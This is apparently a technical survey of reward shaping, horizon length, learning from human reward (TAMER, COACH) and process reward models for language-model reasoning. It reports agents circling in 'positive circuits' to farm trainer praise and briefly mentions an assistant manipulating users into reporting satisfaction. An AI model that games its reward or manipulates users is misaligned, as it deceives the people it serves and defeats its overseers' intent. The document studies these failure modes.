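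Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, worked out how much an inaccurate rating can cost. They assume that $\Phi$ differs from the true optimal value by $\varepsilon$. Their Theorem 3.1 covers an agent that counts one step. There are tasks in which its total reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Their proof constructs such a task. At every step, the agent chooses between a state that costs 0 and one that costs 1. The overseer believes the long-run cost is slightly more than 0.5 from the free states and slightly less than 0.5 from the others. Each belief is off by only a little over 0.5, but together they rank the costly states as better, so the agent incurs a cost of 1 on every step after the first, forever. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the discounted total is 9.

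Theorem 3.2 covers an agent that counts $k$ steps, with $k$ greater than 1. Its loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\gamma^k\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^k}$$

The agent can go wrong only because of the rating at the end of its window. That rating might overvalue the path the agent chooses by up to $\gamma^k\varepsilon$ and undervalue the best path by as much, so the agent loses at most $2\gamma^k\varepsilon$ per window. The next window begins $k$ steps later, so its loss is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^k$, and the losses form a geometric series. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the two formulas give 0.9 for one step, 0.14 for five and 0.05 for ten, leaving out the constant factors. In a task where the total reward for success is 1, a loss of 0.9 would be nearly all of it.

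These figures are somewhat optimistic for $k$ above 1. The theorem assumes that a single policy is best over the next $k$ steps from every state. Such a policy may not exist, because the best action with five steps left can differ from the best action with one step left. An agent meets the bound if it completes each $k$-step plan before making another. For an agent that replans at every step, the usual argument gives a bound of $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.59 for five steps and 0.35 for ten. The error still shrinks as the horizon grows, but much more slowly.

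The theorems also compare worst cases, so in a particular task a longer horizon can do worse than a shorter one if it ends at a state the overseer misjudges. Suppose the overseer of the two routes rates X correctly at 1 but rates Z at 1.2, expecting an extra reward there that doesn't exist. If the agent counts one step, it compares X with Y, both correctly rated, and takes the short route. If it counts two, it compares 0.9 for reaching the goal with 0.81 × 1.2 ≈ 0.97 for reaching Z, and takes the long route. It has to count a third step to avoid the mistake.

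AggreVaTe, an established method for learning from an expert, is the one-step case. The expert estimates the cost still to come after each possible action, and the learner picks the action with the lowest total. Sun and colleagues show that this is the same as maximising one step of shaped reward, with the expert's estimates as the potential. If those estimates are accurate for how the expert would continue, the learner does at least as well as the expert. But the learner judges each action as if the expert would take over afterwards, so it may pass over a good first move whose benefits the expert wouldn't know how to use.

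Sun and colleagues trained one agent on each of several simulated control tasks, learned an imperfect value function from recordings of its behaviour, and used that function as the potential for new agents. On tasks with continuous movement, such as a hopping robot, agents with a one-step horizon learned very little, and good results required a horizon of about 20 to 30 per cent of the full run. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing itself up, horizons of 50 and 100 steps out of 200 clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning without shaping. They tuned only the horizon for each task, and an overseer would also have to find it by trial, since the theorems require knowing $\varepsilon$.

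### Gradually replacing the overseer's rating

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single cut-off. Their method, HuRL, takes a rating $h(s)$, which they call a heuristic, and a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It changes both the reward and the discount factor:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

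At $\lambda = 0$, the agent considers only its immediate reward plus the rating of the next state. At $\lambda = 1$, the rating drops out and the agent faces the original task. For values in between, the formula is equivalent to a weighted average over windows of every length, where a window of $k$ steps has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The average length is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 2 steps at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 20 at 0.95. In the example where the overseer underrates X, the agent switches to the short route once $\lambda$ passes two thirds. HuRL can raise $\lambda$ towards 1 during training, so that the overseer's ratings guide early learning and have less influence later.

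Cheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a row of ten cells. The agent starts in the third cell and can move left or right. A reward of 0.1 lies nearby on the left. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best policy always moves right, despite an early penalty of 0.2. Halving the discount factor without any heuristic produces a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's values as the heuristic doesn't help, because they steer the agent the same way. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent still fails to find the best policy.

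The values of an agent that moves at random make a much better heuristic. A random agent earns even less from the starting cell than the short-sighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row much as the true ones do. With this heuristic, HuRL finds the best policy at $\lambda = 0.5$ or below. The more useful overseer here would be one who underrates every position but ranks them correctly.

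Cheng and colleagues prove part of this. They split the agent's total loss into a bias, which comes from relying on the heuristic, and a regret, which comes from imperfect learning of the modified task, and show that adding a constant to every rating changes neither. If the overseer had rated all the states 0.3 too low, X would still have come out ahead of Y. They conclude that only the relative ordering of states matters, which goes a little further than their theorem. Suppose an overseer ranks every state correctly but makes all the differences ten times too small. An agent that relies on those ratings will give up a distant reward of 1 for an immediate 0.2. A correct ranking is enough when the available actions earn the same immediate reward and their results are certain, as in the choice between X and Y, but otherwise the sizes of the differences matter too.

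The analysis also splits the bias into two parts, one that grows when the heuristic underrates states on the best route, as the overseer did with X, and one that grows when it overrates states the agent actually visits, as with Z at 1.2. Underrating states that neither the best policy nor the agent visits adds no bias. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic estimates, which stay low where data are scarce, provided that the data cover the best route.

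Tests of HuRL on simulated robots used 30 random seeds per task. With ratings learned from recorded behaviour, HuRL generally learned faster than the standard algorithm, though it gained little on one robot and may have settled on a worse solution on another. On the hopping robot, performance dropped with $\lambda$ above 0.98, and the best schedule kept $\lambda$ close to 0.95 throughout, so the overseer's rating never faded out completely in the best runs.

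Plain potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping in these tests, whereas Sun and colleagues found that it helped even over the full horizon. The two groups used different learning algorithms, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that theirs was sensitive to how shaping changes the scale of the rewards. They also point out that shaping alone doesn't shorten the algorithm's horizon, so the agent still faces the whole credit-assignment problem.

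### Advantages cancel, action values do not

An overseer might not have a rating for every state but might still know how well some policy $\mu$, either its own or another model's, would do after a given action. It could then use either the action value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ or the advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$ as the step reward. The two differ only by $V^\mu(s)$, which is the same for every action, so the choice makes no difference on a single step, but it can matter a great deal over a whole run.

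The proof by Jia and colleagues that any policy's advantage can serve as a step reward rests on one identity. Along the runs of a policy $\pi$, the advantages add up on average to the difference in expected total reward between $\pi$ and $\mu$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy that earns the most advantage also earns the most true reward. With no discounting, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the expected change in $V^\mu$. This makes it a shaped reward with $V^\mu$ as the potential, and the sum telescopes again. The action value doesn't subtract $V^\mu(s_t)$, so a sum of action values contains an extra $V^\mu(s_t)$ for every step, and the agent earns more by spending time in states where $\mu$ would do well.

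The counterexample has two steps. The first choice earns nothing and leads to either b or c. At b, the better of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0. At c, the better action earns 2/3 and the other earns 1/2. The best plan is to go to b and earn 1. The policy $\mu$ chooses the worse action in both places, so under $\mu$ b is worth 0 and c is worth 1/2. In this example, b is like a powerful tool that the overseer doesn't know how to use.

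| | Through b | Through c |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Sum of action values of $\mu$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Sum of advantages of $\mu$ | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| First step's advantage alone | 0 | 1/2 |

An agent that adds up action values goes to c and loses a third of the available reward. An agent that adds up advantages goes to b, even though the policy used to compute those advantages would not have used b properly. A myopic agent goes to c even when its reward is the advantage, because the reward for using b properly comes one step later and the agent ignores it. The advantage therefore keeps the overseer's incompetence from affecting the agent only if training uses the total reward over the whole run.

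Jia and colleagues note that researchers widely use approximate action values as rewards when training language models, and warn that this can produce the wrong policy. Using advantages instead doesn't fully solve the problem in practice, because a model that predicts advantages makes errors, and its errors on different steps need not cancel. Jia and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss increases with the length of the run and the size of the prediction error.

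### When the plan ends up in the agent

The same test applies to all these examples. When training compares two actions, each action's total is its long-run value, as measured by the outcome reward, plus the overseer's error. Training selects the worse action if the errors favour it by more than the real difference in value. In the first route example, the one-step error was 0.9 × (0.7 − 1) = −0.27 for X and zero for Y, so it favoured Y by 0.27, while X was really better by only 0.09.

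Any one of five conditions lets an error affect the agent's behaviour, if the error is large enough to pass the test.

1. **The step rewards are plain bonuses, or action values.** Their errors add up over the run instead of cancelling. A longer horizon doesn't remove them, and further training only makes the agent better at collecting the bonuses.
2. **Training stops counting before the run ends.** With potential-based rewards and a horizon of $k$ steps, the remaining error is $\gamma^k$ times the error in the rating of the state where the window closes.
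3. **The ratings do not balance.** This happens if the overseer leaves a non-zero rating on finished work, revises a rating between the agent's arrival and its departure, or uses a learned model whose errors differ from step to step.
4. **The agent stops trying what the overseer underrates.** The best policy is the same as before, but the agent never gathers the experience that would correct its first guess.
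5. **No outcome reward exists apart from the overseer's step scores.** If the scores are exact changes in a rating and training counts the whole run, every run earns the same $-\Phi(s_1)$ and the agent has nothing to learn from. If training does teach it something, through a shorter horizon or through scores that don't cancel, the lesson consists entirely of the overseer's beliefs about which steps are good.

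## What happened when people rewarded an agent's recent actions

When a person trains an agent by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment, the agent often gets no other reward, so everything it learns about the task comes from the trainer's opinion of its actions. Researchers have tested with real trainers how many later key presses the agent should count when it evaluates an action, and the first successful method ignored all later key presses.

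### TAMER: the trainer looks ahead so that the agent needn't

That answer came from TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, describe how it works:

1. The trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative signals. People need a few tenths of a second to react, so TAMER divides each signal among the last few actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each one. The weights follow a curve based on reaction times. It gives no credit to the latest 0.3 seconds, then rises to a peak and tails off.
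2. From these divided signals, the agent fits a model $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$.
3. In each new state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The third step makes TAMER fully myopic: the agent ignores an action's later consequences because Knox and colleagues assume that the trainer has already considered them. In their example, a checkers move loses no pieces but leads to a bad position. A trainer who foresees this will punish the move immediately, so the signal already reflects the move's long-term value. This removes the hard part of credit assignment. The agent only has to match each signal to an action in the last second or so, and learn to predict the signals by ordinary supervised learning (fitting a function to labelled examples).

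The early test was Tetris, where an action is the placement of one piece. By their third game, TAMER agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. Of four methods that learned without a trainer, one was clearing 5 lines by then and the other three were still playing at random, two of them until game 100 and one until game 500. Three of the four later cleared far more lines than TAMER, including a genetic algorithm that peaked at 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. The comparison pools results from separate studies, but it fits Knox and colleagues' expectation that the trainer's knowledge would limit the agent's performance.

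### What a short horizon costs

A longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), examined this limit directly. Knox and Stone write that learning is much simpler with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0, but the reward can then encode only a policy and not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to micromanage the agent. With $\gamma$ near 1, the reward can convey a policy, a goal or a mixture of the two. A trainer could in principle give −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 0, and leave the route to the agent. The agent might then find a better route than the trainer knows, and could find another if that one were blocked.

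Knox and Stone's argument favours a long horizon, but all the earlier projects they reviewed had used short ones. Discount factors for programmed rewards are rarely below 0.9, whereas researchers working with human trainers had mostly chosen values from 0.7 to 0.9. One team had used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its full value. Nobody had remarked on the pattern, and Knox and Stone suspected that it was related to how people give praise.

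People give more reward than punishment, even to agents that perform badly. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Of the 46 trainers Knox and Stone checked from their own Tetris and driving experiments, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

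### Positive circuits

This generosity does little harm to a myopic agent, which only compares the actions available now. If the trainer is equally generous about all of them, the best one still ranks first. For an agent that adds up future rewards, generosity makes it worthwhile to keep the session going. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns net positive reward a "positive circuit". Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle was caught in one because its designers had written a faulty bonus, whereas here the excess reward comes from ordinary human encouragement.

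Suppose a trainer's signals average 0.5 per step wherever the agent goes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that circles forever expects

$$0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.99^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-0.99} = 50$$

If the agent instead walks 19 steps to the goal and the session ends there, the same praise adds up to only about 8.7. To make the goal more attractive than the loop, the trainer would have to add about 50 points to the final step, at one point per key press. An extra 4.5 points would be enough with $\gamma = 0.9$, and a little over one point with $\gamma = 0.7$. With $\gamma = 1$, no finite bonus is enough, because the loop's total reward is infinite.

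Knox and Stone first looked for this effect in mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze the reward models that TAMER had learned from 19 trainers and trained new agents on each model with a range of discount factors ($\gamma$). Each agent had 4,000 attempts of up to 400 steps. At $\gamma = 1$, the agents for all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, and at $\gamma = 0.99$, the agents for 18 of them did. Yet for every trainer, the agent with $\gamma = 1$ collected more of the predicted human reward per attempt than the agent with $\gamma = 0$, so the agents were learning. The researchers watched five of the agents that never reached the top, and all five were repeating a circuit.

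However, these trainers had taught a myopic agent, and people may adapt their signals to the agent they are training. The second experiment therefore gave each trainer an agent that already used the discount factor under test. A simulated robot frog had to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 steps. The agents used VI-TAMER, which learns the reward model as TAMER does but also plans ahead with it. It recalculates the long-run value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. This kept the agent's behaviour close to the best possible for the current reward model, so a failure to reach the water would indicate a problem with the objective rather than slow learning.

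After exclusions, 42 people recruited online trained agents with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training ended after five visits to the water or 300 steps. The success rate fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 0.9 was statistically significant, and the difference between 0 and 1 was very clear, but with only seven to ten people per group, the study could not distinguish 0 from 0.7.

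The trainers did adapt their feedback to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ they all gave mostly reward, while with 0.99 or 1 most gave mostly punishment. One trainer in the 0.9 group noticed that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. In every group, the trainers whose agents never reached the water all had a higher ratio of reward to punishment than any trainer whose agent did. But adapting seldom removed the problem entirely. The reward models of 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3 per cent) contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly punishment.

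A designer could make every signal negative, so that the agent always benefits from finishing. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every ending is good. In a task that can also end in failure, an agent penalized at every step may head for the nearest failure.

### Making the task continue

Their own remedy changes what happens at the goal and keeps the trainer's signals as they are. When the agent reaches the water, it moves back to the start and can keep earning rewards. Rewards from the next round count towards the value of the actions that led to the water.

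If a generous trainer adds 0.5 to the reward at every step of a task that never ends, every policy gains the same 50 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A mistaken potential cancels out in much the same way under potential-based shaping.

Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as an endless task, with 20 to 23 trainers per group after exclusions. Success was now about equally common at discount factors ($\gamma$) of 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, with the highest rate of full success at 0.99. It was lower at $\gamma = 1$, which designers generally avoid in endless tasks because the total reward becomes infinite. The result at 0.99 was the first known case of an agent with a long horizon learning successfully from live human reward, though only in a small maze. The earlier failures came from combining a long horizon with a task that ends.

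### The goal or the path?

If agents with short and long horizons learn the maze equally well, the longer horizon must have some other benefit to justify the added difficulty. Knox and Stone ran two further tests, without more training, on the agents that had learned to reach the water five times. In each test, the agent had 100 steps to reach the goal.

The first test started each agent from ten cells off the shortest path, where an agent that had only memorised the path would often be lost. Agents with higher discount factors found the water more often, and at 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found it from all ten cells. This result is only suggestive, because some agents may have visited more of those cells during training than others.

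For the second test, the researchers blocked the shortest path two cells below the water, so that the actions the trainer had rewarded no longer led to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal. Only 1 of 14 did so at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. This test is better evidence than the first that a longer horizon can transfer the overseer's goal and not only the overseer's plan, because following the plan would have failed.

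Still, ten of the 19 agents didn't find another way round. Looking ahead helps an agent learn the goal only if the rewards carry information about it. As Knox and Stone note, a trainer who gives +1 for each step along the intended route and −1 for any other step communicates only the route, whatever the discount factor. Their participants described training in roughly this way. An agent that looks far ahead in such rewards expects more praise for following the path, but has no reason to prefer the water to any other place where people praise it.

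### When the agent can't plan over the whole task

VI-TAMER can recalculate every cell because there are only 30 of them. In larger tasks an agent has to concentrate on states near its current position, so Knox and Stone built a version that does this. They tested it in the same maze, still as a continuing task with $\gamma$ at 0.99. The typical agent first reached the water after 250 steps, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER, and far fewer agents reached it ten times.

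Their explanation is again that trainers give mostly positive signals. All states start with a value of zero, so the states the agent has visited soon look better than the ones it hasn't, and it stays near them. It then never reaches the states near the goal, so the trainer can't reward it there. This resembles the earlier two-route example, where the agent never tried X again, except that here the trainer has overrated familiar places instead of underrating a new one. Starting unvisited states with optimistic values would encourage exploration, but too much optimism would make the agent ignore the trainer for long periods, which the trainer would probably find frustrating.

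A last experiment added a black pit that counted as failure and was closer to the start than the water was. VI-TAMER in the continuing task again did best. When the task ended at the pit or the water, the agent with the weaker planner reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER did. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding the positive circuits. If so, VI-TAMER did worse because it was better at pursuing a bad objective.

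In an earlier report, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the same researchers had suspected that $\gamma = 0$ would be best in most common tasks that end. After their experiments on continuing tasks, they recommended myopic learning for practical applications, where agents usually can't plan over the whole task, and long horizons for research, because only long horizons might let an agent surpass its trainer.

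### What people mean by a reward

All of this treats a key press as reward for the agent to collect, but the people pressing the keys may mean something else. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared two accounts of what a teacher expects a learner to do: maximise its total reward, or take each signal as a comment on the action it has just performed. In two experiments with a virtual animal, one using isolated actions and one in which the animal learned over time, people's feedback fitted the second account better. Teachers who mean praise as a comment on the last action have no reason to check whether the learner could collect more of it by walking in circles.

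People's feedback also depends on what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog made a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one of these behaviours for two rounds. In the third round every dog made the detour, and the researchers compared the scores participants gave its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

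People scored the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved before. The average was +9.8 when the dog had been bad, −18.3 when it had already been making the detour, and −10.8 when it had been good. TAMER assumes a fixed relation between an action and its reward, so it would have to treat these differences as noise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10, the detour 7 and crossing the green 2. The detour has an advantage of +5 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green, but −3 once the dog reliably takes the shortest route. In both cases the sign matches the participants' feedback. The proposal fits less well for the dog that always makes the detour. The advantage is then zero, but participants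 gave that dog the lowest scores of all. They may have been punishing it for not improving.

If feedback is an advantage, the agent can use it without any model of future reward. The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each signal $f$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This is a policy-gradient update like GRPO's, except that the trainer's number takes the place of the advantage that GRPO calculates from final results. COACH also allows for reaction time by applying each signal to an action a few steps back, and it can let a signal affect still earlier actions by a decreasing amount.

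COACH tolerates some of the excess praise that caused the agents with long horizons to fail. Exact advantages average zero over the actions a policy takes, so a trainer who supplied them would praise and blame equally. Real trainers don't, but the update still points in the right direction on average if the trainer adds the same amount to the score of every action in a state. Trainers also tend to stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that TAMER can then unlearn the behaviour, whereas in COACH no feedback means no change. They used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours from noisy camera images, with a decision every 33 milliseconds.

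Like TAMER, COACH relies on the trainer's foresight, but of a different kind. To give an exact advantage, the trainer would have to know how the agent will continue after the action, not how the trainer would. This is the more permissive of the two questions that Farquhar and colleagues distinguish. It is also harder to answer, because the trainer can't see the agent's policy and has to infer it from behaviour. If the trainer is wrong about where an action leads, COACH has no later reward to correct the mistake.

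### Later studies

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is correct. This holds for each of three kinds of feedback, in which the trainer's number expresses a reward, an advantage or a judgment of whether the action fits the intended policy. The paper also proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three, which matters because a designer rarely knows which kind a new trainer will give.

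People may not stick to one kind of feedback. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined scores that 50 people gave in real time while watching agents play bowling, search for treasure and play hide-and-seek. Within a single run, almost identical stretches of behaviour received very different scores at different moments. A change in the agent's policy could explain such differences across a long training session, but is less likely to explain them within one run. Fatigue, shifting standards and delayed reactions are plausible causes, and none of them provides information about the task. A longer horizon would help with this noise only if the agent also received a more reliable reward later.

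*Pref-GUIDE* learns from preferences, which record only which of two pieces of behaviour is better. This removes the need for a consistent numerical scale, but it's still unclear what people are judging when they compare the two.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

The usual method assumes that people prefer whichever piece of behaviour contains more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people are more likely to compare regret, meaning how far each piece falls short of the best the agent could have done. In one of their examples, each step has a reward of −1 and two agents each take two steps, so both have a total reward of −2. One agent follows the best route, while the other moves away from the goal and has a regret of 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first agent's behaviour.

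If people judge by regret, the function that training fits to their preferences approximates the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, rather than a reward function. The optimal advantage compares each action with the best one available, so the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less.

Using this function as a reward does surprisingly little harm. The highest total reward an agent can earn from any state is 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. It therefore never gains by accepting a lower reward now for the sake of later ones, and the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

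In the counterexample with b and c, a myopic agent rewarded with the advantage of an arbitrary policy $\mu$ went to c because $\mu$ would have made poor use of b. With the optimal advantage, going to b scores 0 and going to c scores 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the myopic agent goes to b. An overseer who judges each action by what the best possible agent could do next can safely train a myopic agent, but this overseer has to know what b makes possible.

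A learned approximation makes the horizon matter again. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between pieces of equal length, so the preferences don't determine that constant. If the best actions come out at +0.1 instead of 0, a loop of such actions builds up a higher total score the longer it lasts, and an agent with a long horizon never finishes. If they come out at −0.1, the agent tries to finish as soon as it can, even when it would do better to carry on. The constant doesn't affect an agent that simply takes the highest-scoring action in each state.

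Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. The myopic agent and the agent that summed the scores performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, each with a reward of zero, moved the best scores closer to 0 but not all the way. The same mechanism kept the robot frog from its water, although in these simulations it did not come from a trainer's generosity.

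Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT fitted a reward model to people's preferences between replies, then trained the chatbot to maximise the score of each reply separately, although a conversation has many turns. If each reply counts as one action, this is a discount factor of 0, a choice that Knox and colleagues call unexplained. It makes sense if the raters were judging regret, because the score would then already include a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. But if raters preferred the more pleasing reply without considering what it would lead to, the score would leave out that effect, and the chatbot had no later reward to learn it from.

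## Where step scores for language models come from

A language model in training writes far more reasoning steps than people could read. Developers therefore train a process reward model (PRM) to score the steps, or use an existing model to do it. A PRM learns from labeled steps, so its scores reflect the judgments, or sometimes only the abilities, of the person or model that labeled them.

### Three things a score can mean

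A high score can mean that a step is valid, that it is likely to lead to success, or that it is what the overseer would have done. These meanings usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ in the earlier question about what fraction of a chessboard's squares hold white pieces at the start of a game. Suppose the overseer's method is to count the pieces, count the squares and reduce the fraction.

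| Step | Valid? | Likely to lead to the right answer? | What the overseer would do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "White has 16 pieces." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "White fills two of the eight rows, which is 2/8." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The squares are alternately light and dark." | Yes | No more than before | No |
| "The sixes in 16/64 cancel, leaving 1/4." | No | Yes | No |

Success also depends on which model continues from the step. A sound opening to a hard proof may be useless to a small model but nearly guarantee that a large one succeeds, so a score of the second kind is always relative to a particular policy.

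### Labels from people

In the first studies, people judged whether each step was correct. The models from those studies are now obsolete, but later work still uses the labels and the labelling method.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version then produced 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether the final answer is right. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often the reasoning contained a mistake.

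| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training nearly tie on final answers but differ widely on reasoning. Written solutions require hundreds of tokens of human work per question, while final answers require one to four. The gap appears in reasoning because the last column counts only solutions with correct final answers, and training on final answers rewards all of those equally. One such solution correctly found that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

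The reasoning figures are rough. Two raters checked each solution. The 19.8 per cent figure would have been 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

The PRM's training labels came from raters who saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it said something false, which is a test of validity, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer, which is a test of success. Seeing the reference solution may also have made raters harsher on methods that differed from it, which would bring in the third meaning.

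An ORM can learn something about steps without step labels. Its running predictions matched the raters' step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final outcomes it had trained on only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the outcome-only model on the ORM's scores instead of directly on final answers, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

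*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a harder set of problems, MATH, and far more labels. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. Labellers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. The researchers showed them the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one path. The researchers' standards still shaped the labels, because prospective labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of the screening questions.

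A step can be valid without bringing a solution much closer to the answer. In an early phase of the labelling, solutions continued from whichever steps the labellers accepted, and they often got stuck in long strings of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress.

In the main phase, labelling stopped at the first negative step. This kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the only extra information was the position of the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives another reason for stopping there, which is that it becomes unclear what "correct" means after an error. If a solution says that White has 12 pieces, reducing 12/64 to 3/16 is good arithmetic on a false number. The same paper sets out the usual training objective. If the PRM gives step $t$ a probability $r_t$ of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step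 $j$ is

$$p(j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

and training raises this probability for the labelled position. If the first three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the chance that the third contains the first error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM's scores to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem, rather than to train a model. They multiplied the step probabilities in each solution and chose the solution with the highest product. The chosen solution was right for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for the ORM and 61.3 for voting.

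This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The PRM learned mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly, while the ORM learned from ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. The ORM's labels also came from checking only the final answer, so some solutions with bad reasoning were marked correct. In a controlled version, the large PRM replaced the labellers and provided labels for training much smaller reward models. These models all learned from the same solutions, but with different labels. One group's labels showed where the first error was, another's showed only whether the large PRM rated the whole solution correct, and a third's came from ordinary answer checks.

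The models trained on labels marking the first error did best at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second. So bad reasoning that passes the answer check accounts for only part of the ORM's disadvantage, and the rest comes from its labels not showing where solutions went wrong. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie on grade-school problems to the small number of step labels in that study. In their own data too, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

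### Labels from rollouts

A program can label steps without human annotators if the final answer is known. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one with the potential to reach the right answer. To label a step, a model called the completer finishes the solution from that point eight times, much as VinePPO does to estimate values. The soft label is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

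Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of rollouts with a binary search. In a wrong solution of 16 steps whose first error is at step 7, rollouts from the end of step 8 all fail, so the error is in the first half. Some rollouts from the ends of steps 4 and 6 succeed, but none from the end of step 7 do, so the first error is at step 7. The search takes four checks instead of the 16 needed to check every step. Their algorithm, OmegaPRM, also reuses earlier rollouts, and it produced 75 times as many labels as the step-by-step method for the same amount of computing. The algorithm still needs questions with known answers.

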